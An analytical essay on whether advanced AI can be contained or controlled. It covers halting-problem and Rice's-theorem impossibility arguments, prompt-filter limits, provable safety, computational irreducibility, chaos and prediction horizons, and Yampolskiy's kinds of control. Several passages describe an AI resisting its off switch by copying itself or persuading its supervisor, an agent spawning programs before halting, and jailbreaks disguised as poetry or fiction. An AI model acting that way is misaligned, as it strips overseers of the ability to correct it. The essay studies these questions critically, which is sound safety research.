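In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended the result to almost every question about what programs do. His theorem covers any property that depends only on which outputs a program gives for which inputs, as long as some programs have the property and others lack it. No program can correctly tell, for every program, whether it has such a property. One such property is answering "no" to every question. To find out whether a machine M halts on an input w, we could write a program that first runs M on w, ignores the result, and then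 answers "no" to any question. This program has the property if M halts and never answers if M doesn't, so a program that could always detect this property or its absence would solve the halting problem. The theorem doesn't cover questions about a program's text, such as whether it has more than 100 lines.

### A perfect harm checker would solve the halting problem

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, applied this reasoning to AI. They imagine a function Harm(R, D) that determines whether running program R on input D will harm people. A control program would then block R if the answer is yes and let it run otherwise. To show that Harm cannot exist, they take an arbitrary Turing machine T with an input I and build this program:

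    HaltHarm(T, I):
        run T on I
        HarmHumans()

HarmHumans() is an explicit procedure that harms people and finishes in finite time. Running T harms nobody, because a Turing machine has no contact with the outside world. HaltHarm therefore does harm if and only if T halts on I, since otherwise it never reaches its second line. A perfect harm checker could thus decide, for every T and I, whether T halts on I, which is impossible.

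Alfonseca and colleagues extend their argument from arbitrary programs to superintelligence by assuming that a superintelligence's program can simulate a universal Turing machine, that its input includes everything such a machine could run, and that its language contains at least one operation that harms people. They conclude that containment is incomputable.

The theorem implies only that no single program can correctly report, in finite time and for every possible program and input, whether harm will result. It doesn't imply that any particular AI is unsafe, or that nobody could prove a particular AI safe. The size of the capability gap doesn't matter, because the proof doesn't depend on intelligence. The same argument applies to a web browser, which also runs whatever programs it receives. The theorem therefore can't explain why a vastly superhuman AI would be uncontrollable if a weaker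 one can be controlled.

The definition of containment is also demanding, because a control strategy has to block every harmful run and allow all the others. If a checker may instead return "don't know" and block whatever it cannot clear, it can be right every time it gives permission. A checker that blocks everything is completely safe but useless. A more useful checker would clear many harmless programs and wrongly block some others.

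Such cautious checkers also have limits. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, call a system accurate if it is never wrong when it answers, and trusted if people assume that it is accurate. They prove that an accurate and trusted system always fails to answer some case that people can prove. In the simplest version, a program runs the system A on the program's own code to ask whether the program will stop. It loops forever if A answers yes, and stops if A gives any other response. Either a yes or a no would therefore be false, so an accurate A has to abstain. The program then stops, and anybody who trusts A can work this out.

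People gain this advantage only by assuming that A is accurate. The program is also contrived to be about A itself, and a second checker might clear it easily. Panigrahy and Sharan count a system as human-level only if it can solve every case that people can prove, so failing on one such program disqualifies it. They accept that looser definitions might avoid the conflict and still be useful.

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016) posted an earlier version of the paper with the same proof, but it went straight from the theorem to an illustration. The 2021 version is more careful. It adds that programmers already deal with incomputable problems by accepting approximate solutions, and that the best case for containment is an "arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate". It also points out that people run billions of programs without a formal guarantee and are confident in them for all practical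 purposes. The researchers doubt that this confidence carries over to superintelligence. They may be right, but that judgment doesn't follow from computability theory.

Particular cases of an undecidable problem can still be solved, as the example used by Alfonseca and colleagues shows. Among all Turing machines with n states that start on a blank tape and eventually halt, the busy beaver is the one that leaves the most symbols behind. No algorithm can identify it for every n. In 2021 the five-state record holder was a machine that halts after 47,176,870 steps, and Alfonseca and colleagues reported that about forty machines had resisted analysis. Three years later an online collaboration accounted for all of the more than 16 trillion five-state machines, proved that none could beat the record, and confirmed the proof by computer.

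Alfonseca and colleagues also argued from Rice's theorem that people might be unable to tell when a superintelligence had arrived, since "display superintelligence" is a property that some programs have and others lack. Fox objects that the theorem covers only properties of the function a program computes. Whether a machine counts as intelligent, contained or moral may depend on how it does its work, such as how much time and memory it uses, in which case the theorem does not apply. This objection does not affect the HaltHarm proof, which doesn't use Rice's theorem.

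### Finite machines and self-modifying ones

Real computers have finite memory, which weakens the argument from the halting problem. A closed machine with M bits of memory has at most 2^M states, so it must either stop or start repeating within that many steps. A large enough computer could in principle check it completely.

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, grants this for any one fixed system. (Artificial general intelligence is AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work.) He then asks for safety certificates that cover all finite hardware configurations, and argues that no algorithm can decide when to issue them. He relies on Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem that no algorithm can determine, for every sentence of first-order logic, whether it is true in all finite structures. The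 reason is again the halting problem. A halting run of a Turing machine fits into a finite table with one row for each step, so a logician can write a sentence that is false in some finite structure exactly when the machine halts.

Even for one fixed system, checking may be too slow to be practical. Gumbau Mezquita gives the example of chess, which has a finite number of positions (about 10^44 by his count), so a correct move always exists, but no computer could check every position. On the standard assumption that certain hard problems have no fast solution, he derives a trilemma: no verifier can be always right, always able to answer and always fast. An engineer can give up the second requirement and reject designs that are too hard to check.

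Gumbau Mezquita's more original theorem concerns systems that modify themselves. Let Φ be a rule that turns each program into its next version, and call a program safe if it has a chosen safety property of the kind Rice's theorem covers. Suppose Φ makes some safe programs unsafe but leaves the safety of others unchanged. He proves that no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether its next version will have the same safety status. The proof applies Rice's theorem to the property "keeps its safety status under Φ".

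The theorem applies only if the function that the next version computes depends solely on the function that the present version computes, and not on the code. As stated, it does not cover neural network training, because two networks can give identical outputs with different weights (the numbers that training adjusts), and further training can then make their outputs differ.

Gumbau Mezquita draws a "Safety–Generality Dichotomy" from the theorem, on which an algorithm can certify that a system will stay safe only if the system eventually stops changing what it does. This is too strong, because a system whose *n*th version prints the number *n* and stops never settles on one behavior, yet anyone can prove that every version will only print a number. The theorem excludes a single test that works for all programs under a given Φ. Gumbau Mezquita says the theorem may not apply if Φ permits only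 a small, fixed set of changes, though the system would then lose some capacity for self-improvement. That loss is the real tension between safety and generality, and nobody has shown how large it would be.

He also proves that any verifier that checks a system's behaviour on only finitely many inputs, and accepts the system if it finds nothing wrong, will accept some system that misbehaves on other inputs. This is a sound warning about testing, but it doesn't apply to proofs, which can cover infinitely many inputs by working from the code.

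### A theorem about filtering prompts

In *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025), Vassilev, of the US standards agency NIST, asks whether any set of guardrails could keep a chatbot from acting on forbidden requests. His main theorem is that for any checker of prompts, there is a truth about forbidden prompts that it can never verify. He concludes that whatever the policy, some adversarial prompts will evade it.

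The proof adapts an argument by Gregory Chaitin about the statement "every program that outputs the prompt x is longer than n bits". There are infinitely many forbidden prompts but only finitely many programs of n bits or fewer, so the statement is true for infinitely many of those prompts. A program can search through all forbidden prompts and all possible proofs until the checker accepts a proof of the statement for some x, and then output x. This program consists of a fixed part plus the number n, and even a billion takes only 30 bits to write down, so for large n the program is much shorter than n bits. If the checker ever accepted such a proof, the program would output x and contradict the statement just proved. So for large n, a checker that accepts only truths can never accept a proof of the statement for any forbidden prompt.

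The unprovable truth is about how far a prompt can be compressed, not whether it is dangerous. A filter can block a request for bomb-making instructions without computing the length of the shortest program that prints the request. The conclusion about evasion therefore doesn't follow, and a chatbot that refuses every prompt is a counterexample to it. Vassilev extends the theorem to real systems, which accept prompts only up to a maximum length, but he uses the same statement about program length.

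His practical worry has better support than his theorem. He lists attacks that disguise a request as poetry, fiction or pictures made of keyboard characters, and cites 2025 tests in which prompt-based attacks on AI agents succeeded almost every time. He recommends that defenders keep searching for new attacks and updating their rules.

### Proofs about one program

The main reply to all of these arguments is that safety doesn't require a checker that works on every program. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge made this reply in *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021). It pointed out that no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but we can still prove Pythagoras' theorem. Likewise, engineers have formally verified entire operating systems. Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated the reply by assuming that a superintelligence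 might run arbitrary programs, and CSER answered that its designers could build it not to. As Turing noted, a person with pencil and paper can also carry out any program, but people have reasons for choosing which ones to carry out.

A small change in a program's design can make its safety much easier to check. Suppose program A goes through all possible proofs from the standard axioms of set theory, and opens the valve on a tank of poison gas if it finds a proof that 0 = 1. Mathematicians are confident that the axioms are consistent, so the valve should stay shut forever. But Kurt Gödel showed that consistent axioms of this kind cannot prove their own consistency, so nobody can prove from these axioms that program A is safe. (Stronger axioms would be enough for anyone willing to trust them.) Program B is the same except that it stops after a billion steps. An engineer can find out whether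 program B is safe by disconnecting the valve and running the program for a few seconds. However, the step limit also means that program B will never examine the longer proofs.

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, make the step limit a design principle. They assume a judge function that takes an input and an output and returns true if the output is acceptable. An ordinary neural network does a fixed amount of arithmetic and always halts. If its input has L bits, whether it is aligned is decidable, because one could run it on all 2^L possible inputs and apply the judge to every output. This is impractical, since a prompt of only 100 characters at eight bits each has about 10^241 possible values.

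Melo and colleagues therefore prefer a filter. The network computes an answer, the judge checks it, and the system substitutes a harmless default if the judge rejects it. Every output is then acceptable by construction, and nobody has to analyse the network. An AI agent needs one more safeguard, because it calls its network in a loop that might never end. A step counter can force the agent into a final state, or its designers can give it a penalty for running that eventually outweighs any reward for continuing.

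Guaranteed halting is not quite enough to make a system's other properties decidable, although they claim it is. For example, a program could take a number *k*, run a machine T for *k* steps, and output "harm" if T has halted by then and "safe" otherwise. This program halts on every input, but deciding whether it ever outputs "harm" would require solving the halting problem for T. The inputs have to be bounded as well, as they are in the neural network example. Gumbau Mezquita raises a different objection, that a certificate for one finite machine does not extend to all finite machines. That is true, but a developer who sets a maximum size for the machine and its inputs has only finitely many machines and inputs to consider.

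A larger gap is that a machine's effects can continue after it halts. An agent that stops after 1,000 steps may have started another program on somebody else's computer at step 999. The judge would have to recognise the danger from the command that started that program. Melo and colleagues concede that defining the judge is the main difficulty in practice, and that even if a question about alignment is decidable, the answer may be "no".

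### Provably safe systems and the trouble with "harm"

Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argued in 2023 that systems with proofs of safety are the only path to controllable AGI. In *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark describes a method he calls vericoding. A person writes a formal specification of what some software should do, and an AI writes both the software and a proof that it meets the specification. The person can then check the proof with a small proof checker, without having to trust the AI.

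However, developers make today's leading models by adjusting billions of weights until the outputs are good, not by assembling parts with known properties. Proving that each pass through the network halts is easy, because it takes a fixed number of steps, but other properties are hard to prove because the weights provide little that a proof could use. CSER, too, claimed only that prediction is possible in principle, and warned that complex programs may still have unintended consequences.

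Tegmark's answer is to use the network as a source of knowledge rather than as the final product. People can write down a modest part of what they know as computer code, and he conjectures that the part of a network's knowledge that can be written as code grows with its intelligence. If so, a superintelligence could turn much of what it had learned into code that comes with a proof. But the knowledge that is hard to write as code may include the abilities that make networks useful. Programmers spent decades failing to write rules that recognise a cat in a photograph, which trained networks do easily.

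Proofs about systems that contain language models also depend on premises, which may fail when they matter most. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026) presents machine-checked guarantees for such systems, including one about how sensitive a text's embedding (the list of numbers that represents it inside the system) is to edits. This guarantee held wherever its premise did. On one benchmark, the premise was true for 98 to 100 percent of long paragraphs but only 20 to 30 percent of short adversarial queries.

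Even a perfect proof shows only that a program meets its specification, and nobody has a formal specification of harm. Alfonseca and colleagues didn't need one, because they wrote HarmHumans() into their program as a given and proved that a perfect checker would be impossible even with a perfect definition. But a proof that an AI is safe would need one. An engineer might prove, from a model of a robot arm, that it will never press on anything with more than 50 newtons of force. That wouldn't prove that the robot will never harm anyone, because it could also harm people by blocking a fire exit.

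Fox calls this an intermediate problem, between knowing what people want from machines and ensuring that machines do it. He quotes Bertrand Russell's remark that "Everything is vague to a degree you do not realize". He sees a possible way forward in the computer scientist Stuart Russell's proposal that machines should learn what people want, so that nobody has to write it down. The specification would then be learned, and a proof that the system meets it would be only as good as what the machine had learned. For the near future, then, proofs are more likely to cover narrow properties, such as which files an agent can open, than harmlessness as a whole.

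### Computational irreducibility

The halting problem arises from questions about what a program will *ever* do. Stephen Wolfram, a physicist and software entrepreneur, has long claimed that prediction can also be hard when anyone could get the answer by waiting, such as what state a system will be in after a million steps. He calls a process computationally irreducible if its result can't be found with substantially less work than running it. Hyperdimensional's *On AI "Black Boxes"* quotes him as saying that predicting a system can take this much work even for someone who has all the information about it.

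His favourite example is Rule 30. It starts with a single black cell (1) in a row of white cells (0), and computes each new row from the one above. A new cell is black if either the cell above and to the left is black, or at least one of the cells directly above and above to the right is black, but not both. The column below the starting cell begins 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 and continues with no visible pattern. In *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes*, Wolfram (2019) offered money for answers to three questions about this column. One is whether finding the *n*th cell always takes work at least proportional to *n*. A yes would establish a modest form of irreducibility, since running the rule directly takes work proportional to *n*².

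Even simpler questions about Rule 30 have proved hard. Wolfram also asked whether the centre column ever starts repeating itself. It doesn't in the first billion steps, but the question was still open in September 2026, according to *Finite Configurations Cannot Generate a Constant Trace in Rule 30* (2026). The paper does show that the centre column can't stay white for ever if the starting row has some black cells but only finitely many.

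A close relative of Rule 30 turns out to have a shortcut. *Symmetric Nonlinear Cellular Automata as Algebraic References for Rule 30* (2026) proves a formula for Rule 22, under which a cell becomes black when exactly one of the three cells above it is black. The number of black cells at step *m* is

2^(number of 1s in the binary form of ⌊*m*/2⌋) × 3^(*m* mod 2),

where ⌊*m*/2⌋ is half of *m*, rounded down. At step 1,000, half of *m* is 500, which is 111110100 in binary and has six 1s, so there are 2^6 = 64 black cells. Nobody needs to compute the 999 rows in between. Whether a comparable shortcut exists for Rule 30 remains open.

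Irreducibility is thus unproved even for Wolfram's standard example. Complexity theorists have known since the 1960s that some problems take a minimum amount of time to solve, but those theorems concern the hardest cases of specially constructed problems. Wolfram's broader case rests on his Principle of Computational Equivalence, the hypothesis that almost any process that isn't obviously simple is as computationally sophisticated as any other. As one piece of evidence for it, Wolfram Science's *The Wolfram 2,3 Turing Machine Research Prize* records Alex Smith's proof that a Turing machine with just two states and three symbols is universal. The proof shows that very simple machines can run any program given the right input, but not that most systems do anything irreducible.

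*Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* (Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues, 2026) argues from the theorems of Gödel and Turing that any sufficiently expressive AI will behave in undecidable and irreducible ways. This argument has the same gap, because a system that can run any program need not run the intractable ones, just as a person with a pencil need not work through them.

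If the behaviour of advanced AI is irreducible, people could not predict it in full detail with less computation than running the system takes. They could still run a copy, but this would not predict the AI's responses to inputs it has yet to receive. The AI would face the same limit when predicting other irreducible systems. In *Can AI Solve Science?*, Wolfram treats irreducibility as a hard limit on what AI can do for science.

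Irreducibility would also still allow many useful predictions. *Setting the demons loose* argues that it is guaranteed to rule out only the most accurate and precise predictions, whereas those that matter in science and in practice are usually less exact. In Rule 30, for example, black cells can spread by at most one place per step, so a cell 1,001 places from the centre is certain to be white at step 1,000, even if the centre column is hard to compute. A proof that an AI's decisions will stay within an acceptable range could work in the same way.

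## How chaos limits prediction for any intelligence

Computational irreducibility makes prediction take a lot of computation, but a big enough computer could still do it. Chaos also limits prediction, and more computation can't remove that limit because it comes from imperfect knowledge of the initial conditions.

Around 1960, Edward Lorenz, a meteorologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, discovered by accident that tiny changes in a weather simulation's starting values could lead to very different results. His computer was simulating a simplified atmosphere with twelve equations. To examine part of a simulation more closely, he restarted it with numbers from an earlier printout. After two simulated months, the new results looked nothing like the old ones. The computer worked with six decimal places but printed only three, so Lorenz had entered rounded values. According to the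 American Physical Society, one value in the computer's memory was .506127, and Lorenz had typed .506.

The simulation involved no chance, so the full numbers would have reproduced the old weather exactly. In *The Essence of Chaos* (2005), Lorenz recalled that the differences doubled about every four days until all resemblance disappeared, somewhere in the second month. The arithmetic agrees with him. A difference of 0.000127 must double about twelve times to become as large as .506 itself, and twelve doublings of four days each take 48 days. This exponential growth of tiny initial differences is called sensitive dependence. (Whether an agent's reflection on its values behaves in the same way is a separate question, on which the weather is no evidence.)

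### The prediction horizon

If errors grow exponentially, then

error(t) = error(0) × e^(λt),

where λ, the Lyapunov exponent, is the rate of growth. Errors double every (ln 2)/λ. A forecast stays useful until its error reaches the largest size the forecaster can tolerate. Putting that size on the left and solving for t gives the prediction horizon:

horizon = (1/λ) × ln(tolerable error / initial error).

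The prediction horizon grows only with the logarithm of measurement precision, so large improvements in measurement add little to it. Making the initial error 1000 times smaller extends the horizon by ln(1000)/λ, where λ is the exponential growth rate of the error. That is about ten doubling times, so if errors double every five days, forecasters gain about 50 days.

In the mid-1960s, a committee under the meteorologist Jule Charney ran pairs of slightly different forecasts and made the first estimate of how long errors take to double in the real atmosphere: five days. As models improved, the estimate fell to about three days by 1970 and two by the early 1980s. At two days per doubling, the same thousandfold improvement extends the forecast by 20 days.

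Even that is too optimistic, because small features of the weather change much faster than large ones. Lorenz pointed out that a thunderstorm can double its severity in less than an hour, so an error about its details should double as quickly, and ten doublings would take less than ten hours. Errors about thunderstorms spread to larger weather systems, and Lorenz concluded that a model detailed enough to follow every storm would extend useful forecasts by only a few hours.

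If smaller errors grow faster than larger ones, there may be a limit to how far ahead anyone can forecast, however precise the measurements. Suppose that the first tenfold improvement in precision adds five days and each further one adds half as much as the last. The gains are then 5, 2.5, 1.25 days and so on, and their total never exceeds ten days. These numbers are illustrative, but the first is realistic. Useful forecasts now reach about ten days, and *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) cites a 2019 estimate that a tenfold reduction in initial error would extend them to about 15 days in the middle latitudes. If errors doubled every five days whatever their size, the same reduction would add almost 17 days.

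The exponential law is also an average. *Chaos* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2008) explains that errors in a chaotic system shrink for a while in some states and grow quickly in others, so some forecasts are much better than the average horizon suggests. Growth also stops once two forecasts differ as much as the weather on two randomly chosen days.

### What better modelling gains

Forecasts go wrong because of faulty models as well as faulty measurements, and a more intelligent forecaster could build a better model. Lorenz described an estimate that a perfect model around 1990 would have made three-day forecasts as good as the one-day forecasts of the time, and two-week forecasts as good as the one-week ones. The estimate assumed the observations then available and errors that double every two days.

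AI weather models now outperform the best physics-based ones on many common measures of accuracy, with a tiny fraction of the computation, according to Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*. Yet the model they trained on records of the real atmosphere made useful forecasts only up to 9.1 days ahead.

Earlier pessimists about data-driven forecasting were badly wrong, so it would be rash to conclude that AI has reached the limit. By one estimate, learning to forecast from past weather would take about 10^30 years of records, but today's AI models do it with about forty years. Hassanzadeh and colleagues suggest that this is possible because the training data leave out small, fast features of the weather, so the models learn how those features usually affect the large ones without reproducing the rapid growth of errors in them.

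They tested this with Pangu-Weather, an AI model with versions that advance the weather by 24, 6, 3 or 1 hours at a time. The 24-hour version made useful forecasts for 9.3 days. The 1-hour version, which was trained on more detailed changes, made them for only 2.0 days, and its small errors grew much faster. It also takes 24 times as many steps, so its own mistakes can build up more. But step length doesn't seem to explain the whole difference, because in a simplified atmosphere, models trained without the small-scale variables mostly kept their slow error growth even with the shortest steps. Leaving out detail can therefore improve forecasts of large weather patterns.

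The same finding makes it hard to infer the real limit from an AI model. Vonich and Hakim adjusted the initial conditions for 732 forecasts starting in 2020 to make GraphCast, another AI weather model, match the weather that followed. Its ten-day errors fell by 86 percent. In a smaller set of longer runs, forecasts of the large-scale pressure pattern stayed useful for 27.5 days, about twice the traditional limit. But choosing these starting conditions requires knowing the later weather. When Vonich and Hakim gave the same conditions to Pangu-Weather, its errors fell by at most 21 percent, which suggests that many of the adjustments compensated for GraphCast's faults. They leave open whether anyone could find such starting conditions in time to make a real forecast.

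### Tasks with a low ceiling

In AI Impacts' *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (2023), Jeffrey Heninger and Aysja Johnson used chaos theory to examine how far a superintelligence could outdo people. People might be close to the best possible performance at a task because it is so easy that they already do it almost perfectly, like noughts and crosses, or because it is so hard that nobody could do it well. Chess is neither, so computers could pull far ahead of people. Heninger and Johnson use pinball as their example of a task that is too hard for anyone to do well.

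AI Impacts' *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* calculates how quickly errors grow when a ball bounces without friction between three round discs. Each disc has radius R, and the gaps between discs are at least L. A small error in where the ball strikes a disc changes the angle of the surface it meets, and reflection doubles that change. By the time the ball reaches the next disc, the error is at least 2L/R times as large. With discs of radius 2 cm and gaps of 5 cm, the error grows by a factor of five per bounce. An error the width of an atom, 10^−10 metres, grows to 2.4 cm after twelve bounces, and the ball may then miss the next disc.

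The horizon formula implies that greater precision extends a prediction by only a few bounces. Someone who can place the ball to within a tenth of a millimetre loses track of it after about three bounces. Placing it a million times more precisely, to within the width of an atom, adds fewer than nine bounces. Quantum mechanics rules out extending the prediction much further, because fixing the ball's position more exactly makes its velocity less certain.

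Heninger and Johnson's other examples include weather, solar storms and, more tentatively, markets and human brains. They also mention the slow churning of rock in the Earth's mantle, which may be chaotic. But errors in predicting it probably take at least 100,000 years to grow noticeably, so chaos there would not stop anyone from predicting an eruption next month.

The brain matters most for the argument about superintelligence, because an AI that could simulate a person exactly could test thousands of messages on the simulation and send the person the one that worked. AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023) collects evidence that this would fail. In one experiment, the retina's response to a flashing light repeated every flash at low frequencies, every second flash above 9 flashes a second, and every fourth flash above 12. Above 15, the response became chaotic. Single neurons and small neural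 networks can also behave chaotically, with errors growing substantially in less than a second. Evidence of chaos in the brain as a whole is mixed, and researchers disagree about whether normal electrical recordings show chaos or noise.

Chaos is a good argument against exact simulation but a weaker one against manipulation. Advertisers and con artists manipulate people without knowing the state of their neurons. They rely on how people generally behave, and a superintelligence could know far more about that than they do.

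Heninger and Johnson concede that a chaotic system's statistics often remain predictable even when nobody can predict exactly what the system will do. No one can say whether it will rain in London on a given day next January, but January will almost certainly be colder than July. Lorenz gives a more surprising example. More than 20 kilometres above the equator, the wind blows from the east for about a year and then from the west for about a year, so forecasters can often predict it a year or two ahead. In some chaotic systems, however, the statistics themselves change unpredictably. A superintelligence might still find patterns that people have missed.

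AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023), by Heninger and Johnson, also considers a stronger conclusion, drawn by Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman, that intelligence gives less advantage in pursuing long-term goals. Barak and Edelman cite Swedish data in which doctors, lawyers and economists had higher cognitive ability than mayors, members of parliament and chief executives. Heninger and Johnson reply that finding good rules of thumb for a chaotic world is itself difficult, and that chief executives may need charm as well as intelligence. They doubt that people with narrow AI tools could compete with a superintelligence. They think chaos reduces the benefit of extra intelligence in some tasks but does not eliminate it.

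### Long plans and steering

Chaos supports one part of the case from the beginning of this report, because people cannot foresee the long-run effects of a superintelligence's actions wherever those effects pass through chaotic systems. The superintelligence cannot foresee them either. A large capability gap makes little difference, since even measuring a thousand times more precisely extends a forecast only by the time it takes errors to double about ten times.

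Chaos counts against some of the plans people attribute to superintelligence. Heninger and Johnson describe a story in which an AI confined to a box says something that slightly alters its listener's tone of voice. This affects the next person he meets, and a long chain of events leads to factories that can kill everyone. They call this kind of argument ridiculous, because at some point the plan would depend on a chaotic system that no intelligence could predict. They admit that they know the story only from conversation and that few people's worries rest on it.

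A more plausible plan would not need long forecasts, because control seldom requires them. A car pointed one degree off the direction of a straight road will be 17 metres off course after a kilometre, and no driver can aim accurately enough to cross a country with closed eyes. But almost any driver can cross one by watching the road and correcting the wheel every second or so, which requires predicting only as far as the next few corrections.

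The same holds when errors grow exponentially. If a controller measures a system at regular intervals and each time brings the error back down to the accuracy of the measurement, the error never exceeds

measurement error × e^(λ × interval).

If errors double every two days and the controller corrects them once a day, the error grows to 1.41 times the measurement error before each correction, whether the controller keeps going for a week or a century. AI Impacts says this requires corrections that come before the errors have grown too large and that can counteract whatever the chaos amplifies. The second requirement may be impossible for a brain that amplifies the random motion of its molecules, because the controller would have to intervene at the scale of atoms.

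*Chaos Alone Is No Bar to Superintelligence* adds that one can change a system so that it stops being chaotic. A double pendulum, which is one pendulum hanging from another, swings chaotically when left alone, but fast enough vibration can hold it upright. Expert pinball players do something similar when they catch the ball on a flipper and aim it at a ramp, keeping it away from the parts of the table where they can't predict its path. The essay's main objection is that the argument from chaos proves too much. If unpredictable systems prevented effective long-term planning, people could not have built cities or reached the Moon. To show that a superintelligence could not outmanoeuvre people, one would have to show that people have already found nearly all the regularities worth exploiting, and nobody has shown this.

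Feedback also weakens step 3 of the case, that people cannot control what they cannot predict. A driver doesn't know what the traffic will do in ten minutes but controls the car anyway. Similarly, people might control an AI without foreseeing its conduct if they can see what it is doing and still correct it. The interval between corrections then matters a great deal. If a mind runs at 1000 times human speed and a supervisor reviews its work once a day, it has the equivalent of almost three years between reviews. No later correction helps if it has done something irreversible in that time.

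## Whether a weaker party can control a stronger one

Frequent corrections let people control an AI whose conduct they cannot predict, but only if the AI accepts the corrections or has no way to avoid them. Unlike a car, which cannot resist its driver, a system far better than its supervisors at planning, persuasion and hacking might resist in many ways. The supervisors could then be unable to stop it even if they saw exactly what was going wrong.

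### Four kinds of control

In *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Yampolskiy imagines a passenger who says "Please stop the car!" to a self-driving car. The car's response depends on the kind of control it is under:

- Under explicit control, it stops at once, even in the middle of a motorway.
- Under implicit control, it stops at the first safe place, such as the hard shoulder.
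- Under aligned control, it guesses that the passenger wants a toilet and drives to the next rest stop.
- Under delegated control, it doesn't wait for an order. It stops at a gym because it believes that the passenger would benefit from a workout.

Yampolskiy argues that none of the four can guarantee both safety and human authority. An explicitly controlled AI carries out foolish and malicious orders. Under delegated control, the AI may look after people well, but it makes the decisions. He treats implicit and aligned control as compromises that guarantee neither, and concludes that humanity is "either protected or respected, but not both". (Some people hope to escape the choice by merging with machines. He expects the brain to be the slow part of any such hybrid and eventually to drop out of its decisions.)

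Yampolskiy's proof against explicit control is a paradox. Someone orders the AI, "Disobey!" The AI can obey only by disobeying, and if it disobeys, it has done what the order required. Nothing it does can count as simply following the order, so Yampolskiy considers it uncontrolled either way.

But people don't lose control by giving an order that nobody could carry out. The car can reply that the order makes no sense, and still stop the next time the passenger says "stop". A sergeant could give a private the same order, so the paradox can't show that control gets harder as the controlled party gets smarter.

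Yampolskiy's better argument is that people give bad orders. If any user can command a powerful AI, everyone else is at that user's mercy, but an AI that refuses bad orders overrules the person who gave them. This is a serious problem, but it is mainly about dividing authority among people, and institutions already have partial solutions, such as bank software that lets customers move only their own money.

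Yampolskiy argues against delegated control on the grounds that a superintelligent adviser with the same values as people would not be very useful, so a useful one must have different values and would end up imposing them. This overlooks differences in knowledge. A doctor and her patient can both want the patient to recover, and she is useful because she knows more medicine. His stronger argument is that people today might reject the values of a much wiser humanity, and would not be in control if an AI acted on those values now.

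His four kinds of control also conflate how much the car works out for itself with who has the last word. A car could stop at the gym on its own initiative and still drive on when the passenger objects. People could therefore have a system that uses its own judgment and accepts correction, provided it keeps accepting correction as it becomes more capable. Yampolskiy expects autonomy to rise and control to fall as capability increases, but neither has to happen. The best chess programs are far stronger than any human player, and their users can still close them at any time. He accepts that developers could trade some capability for some control, and that the resulting system might be very useful and carry only limited risk.

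### Requisite variety

Yampolskiy also draws on cybernetics, the study of regulation in machines and living things. In the 1950s Ross Ashby, later an author of the good regulator theorem, argued that a regulator needs as many responses as there are disturbances to counter. *The Law of Requisite Variety* gives his principle as

V(E) ≥ V(D) − V(R) − K.

V stands for variety, the number of possibilities, which can be measured in bits, with each extra bit doubling the number. D is the set of disturbances, R the set of the regulator's responses, and E the set of resulting states of what the regulator is trying to keep steady. K is the variety removed by passive buffering, such as insulation in a house.

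Suppose a machine can go wrong in 64 ways (6 bits), its operator has 8 responses (3 bits), and buffering removes 1 bit. Then V(E) is at least 6 − 3 − 1 = 2 bits, so the operator can't reduce the possible results to fewer than four. Getting the same result every time would take 32 responses.

A table with 64 rows for the disturbances and 8 columns for the responses shows why, if we first ignore the buffering. Each cell contains the result of meeting its row's disturbance with its column's response. The law assumes that different disturbances lead to different results if the response stays the same, so no result appears twice in a column. Any one result therefore appears at most 8 times in the table and can be the outcome for at most 8 rows, so the 64 rows need at least 8 results. One bit of buffering halves that minimum to 4.

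The law looks discouraging when applied to superintelligence. If a system can act in a million ways (about 20 bits) and its supervisor can only allow or stop each action (1 bit), it seems that about 19 bits of variety are left uncontrolled.

However, the supervisor only needs an acceptable result each time, not the same one. Stopping a machine also produces much the same result whatever the machine was about to do, which breaks the assumption about columns, so a working off switch can deal with a million different actions. Dewhurst (1991), in *The Status of Requisite Variety*, called the law "a limited tautology" and warned that treating it as an empirical truth could make designers overlook effective controllers. The same reply applies to the definition of a controllable system that Yampolskiy cites from control theory. It requires a control signal that can move the system through its whole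 range of states, but people only need to keep an AI out of the dangerous ones.

An off switch helps only if the supervisor knows when to press it, which may require judging the work of a stronger system, and if pressing it still stops the AI. An AI trying to keep running might copy itself to another computer or persuade the supervisor not to stop it. Trying to stop it would then lead to many different results, so the supervisor would need more responses. Requisite variety is therefore a poor objection to controlling a machine that is merely powerful, but a better one if the machine also resists control.

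Ashby found another limit, this one on control by feedback. A regulator that works by correcting errors can't prevent all of them, because the errors are its only source of information. A thermostat, for example, responds to an open window only after the room gets colder. This limit does no harm if the errors are small and people can reverse them.

### Ants, gorillas and children

Much of the popular case rests on comparisons with animals. Besides Hunt and Yampolskiy's ant at a football game, a common example is the gorilla, whose survival now depends more on people than on gorillas. Stuart Russell uses the term "gorilla problem" for the similar position humans would be in with a smarter AI. Yampolskiy quotes a similar remark that people control tigers by being smarter, not stronger.

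The gorilla comparison suggests that a large lead in intelligence can give one species power over another's future, and that the stronger species can do great damage without being hostile. People cleared much of the gorillas' forest to get farmland, timber and minerals.

But gorillas did not design people. They could not choose human motives, test early humans in thousands of staged situations, examine their brains or keep only the ones who were kind to gorillas. AI developers can do versions of all these things. In a passage that Yampolskiy quotes, the AI researchers Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter call this humanity's "one key advantage". They accept that control may be nearly impossible if the AI is far more capable than people and is trying to escape, but its designers can influence whether it tries.

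The size of the advantage depends on how reliably training produces the intended aims. Developers may be wrong about those aims, like the makers of the imaginary robot that painted the ground red. The comparison with gorillas therefore doesn't prove that people will lose control, though they still could.

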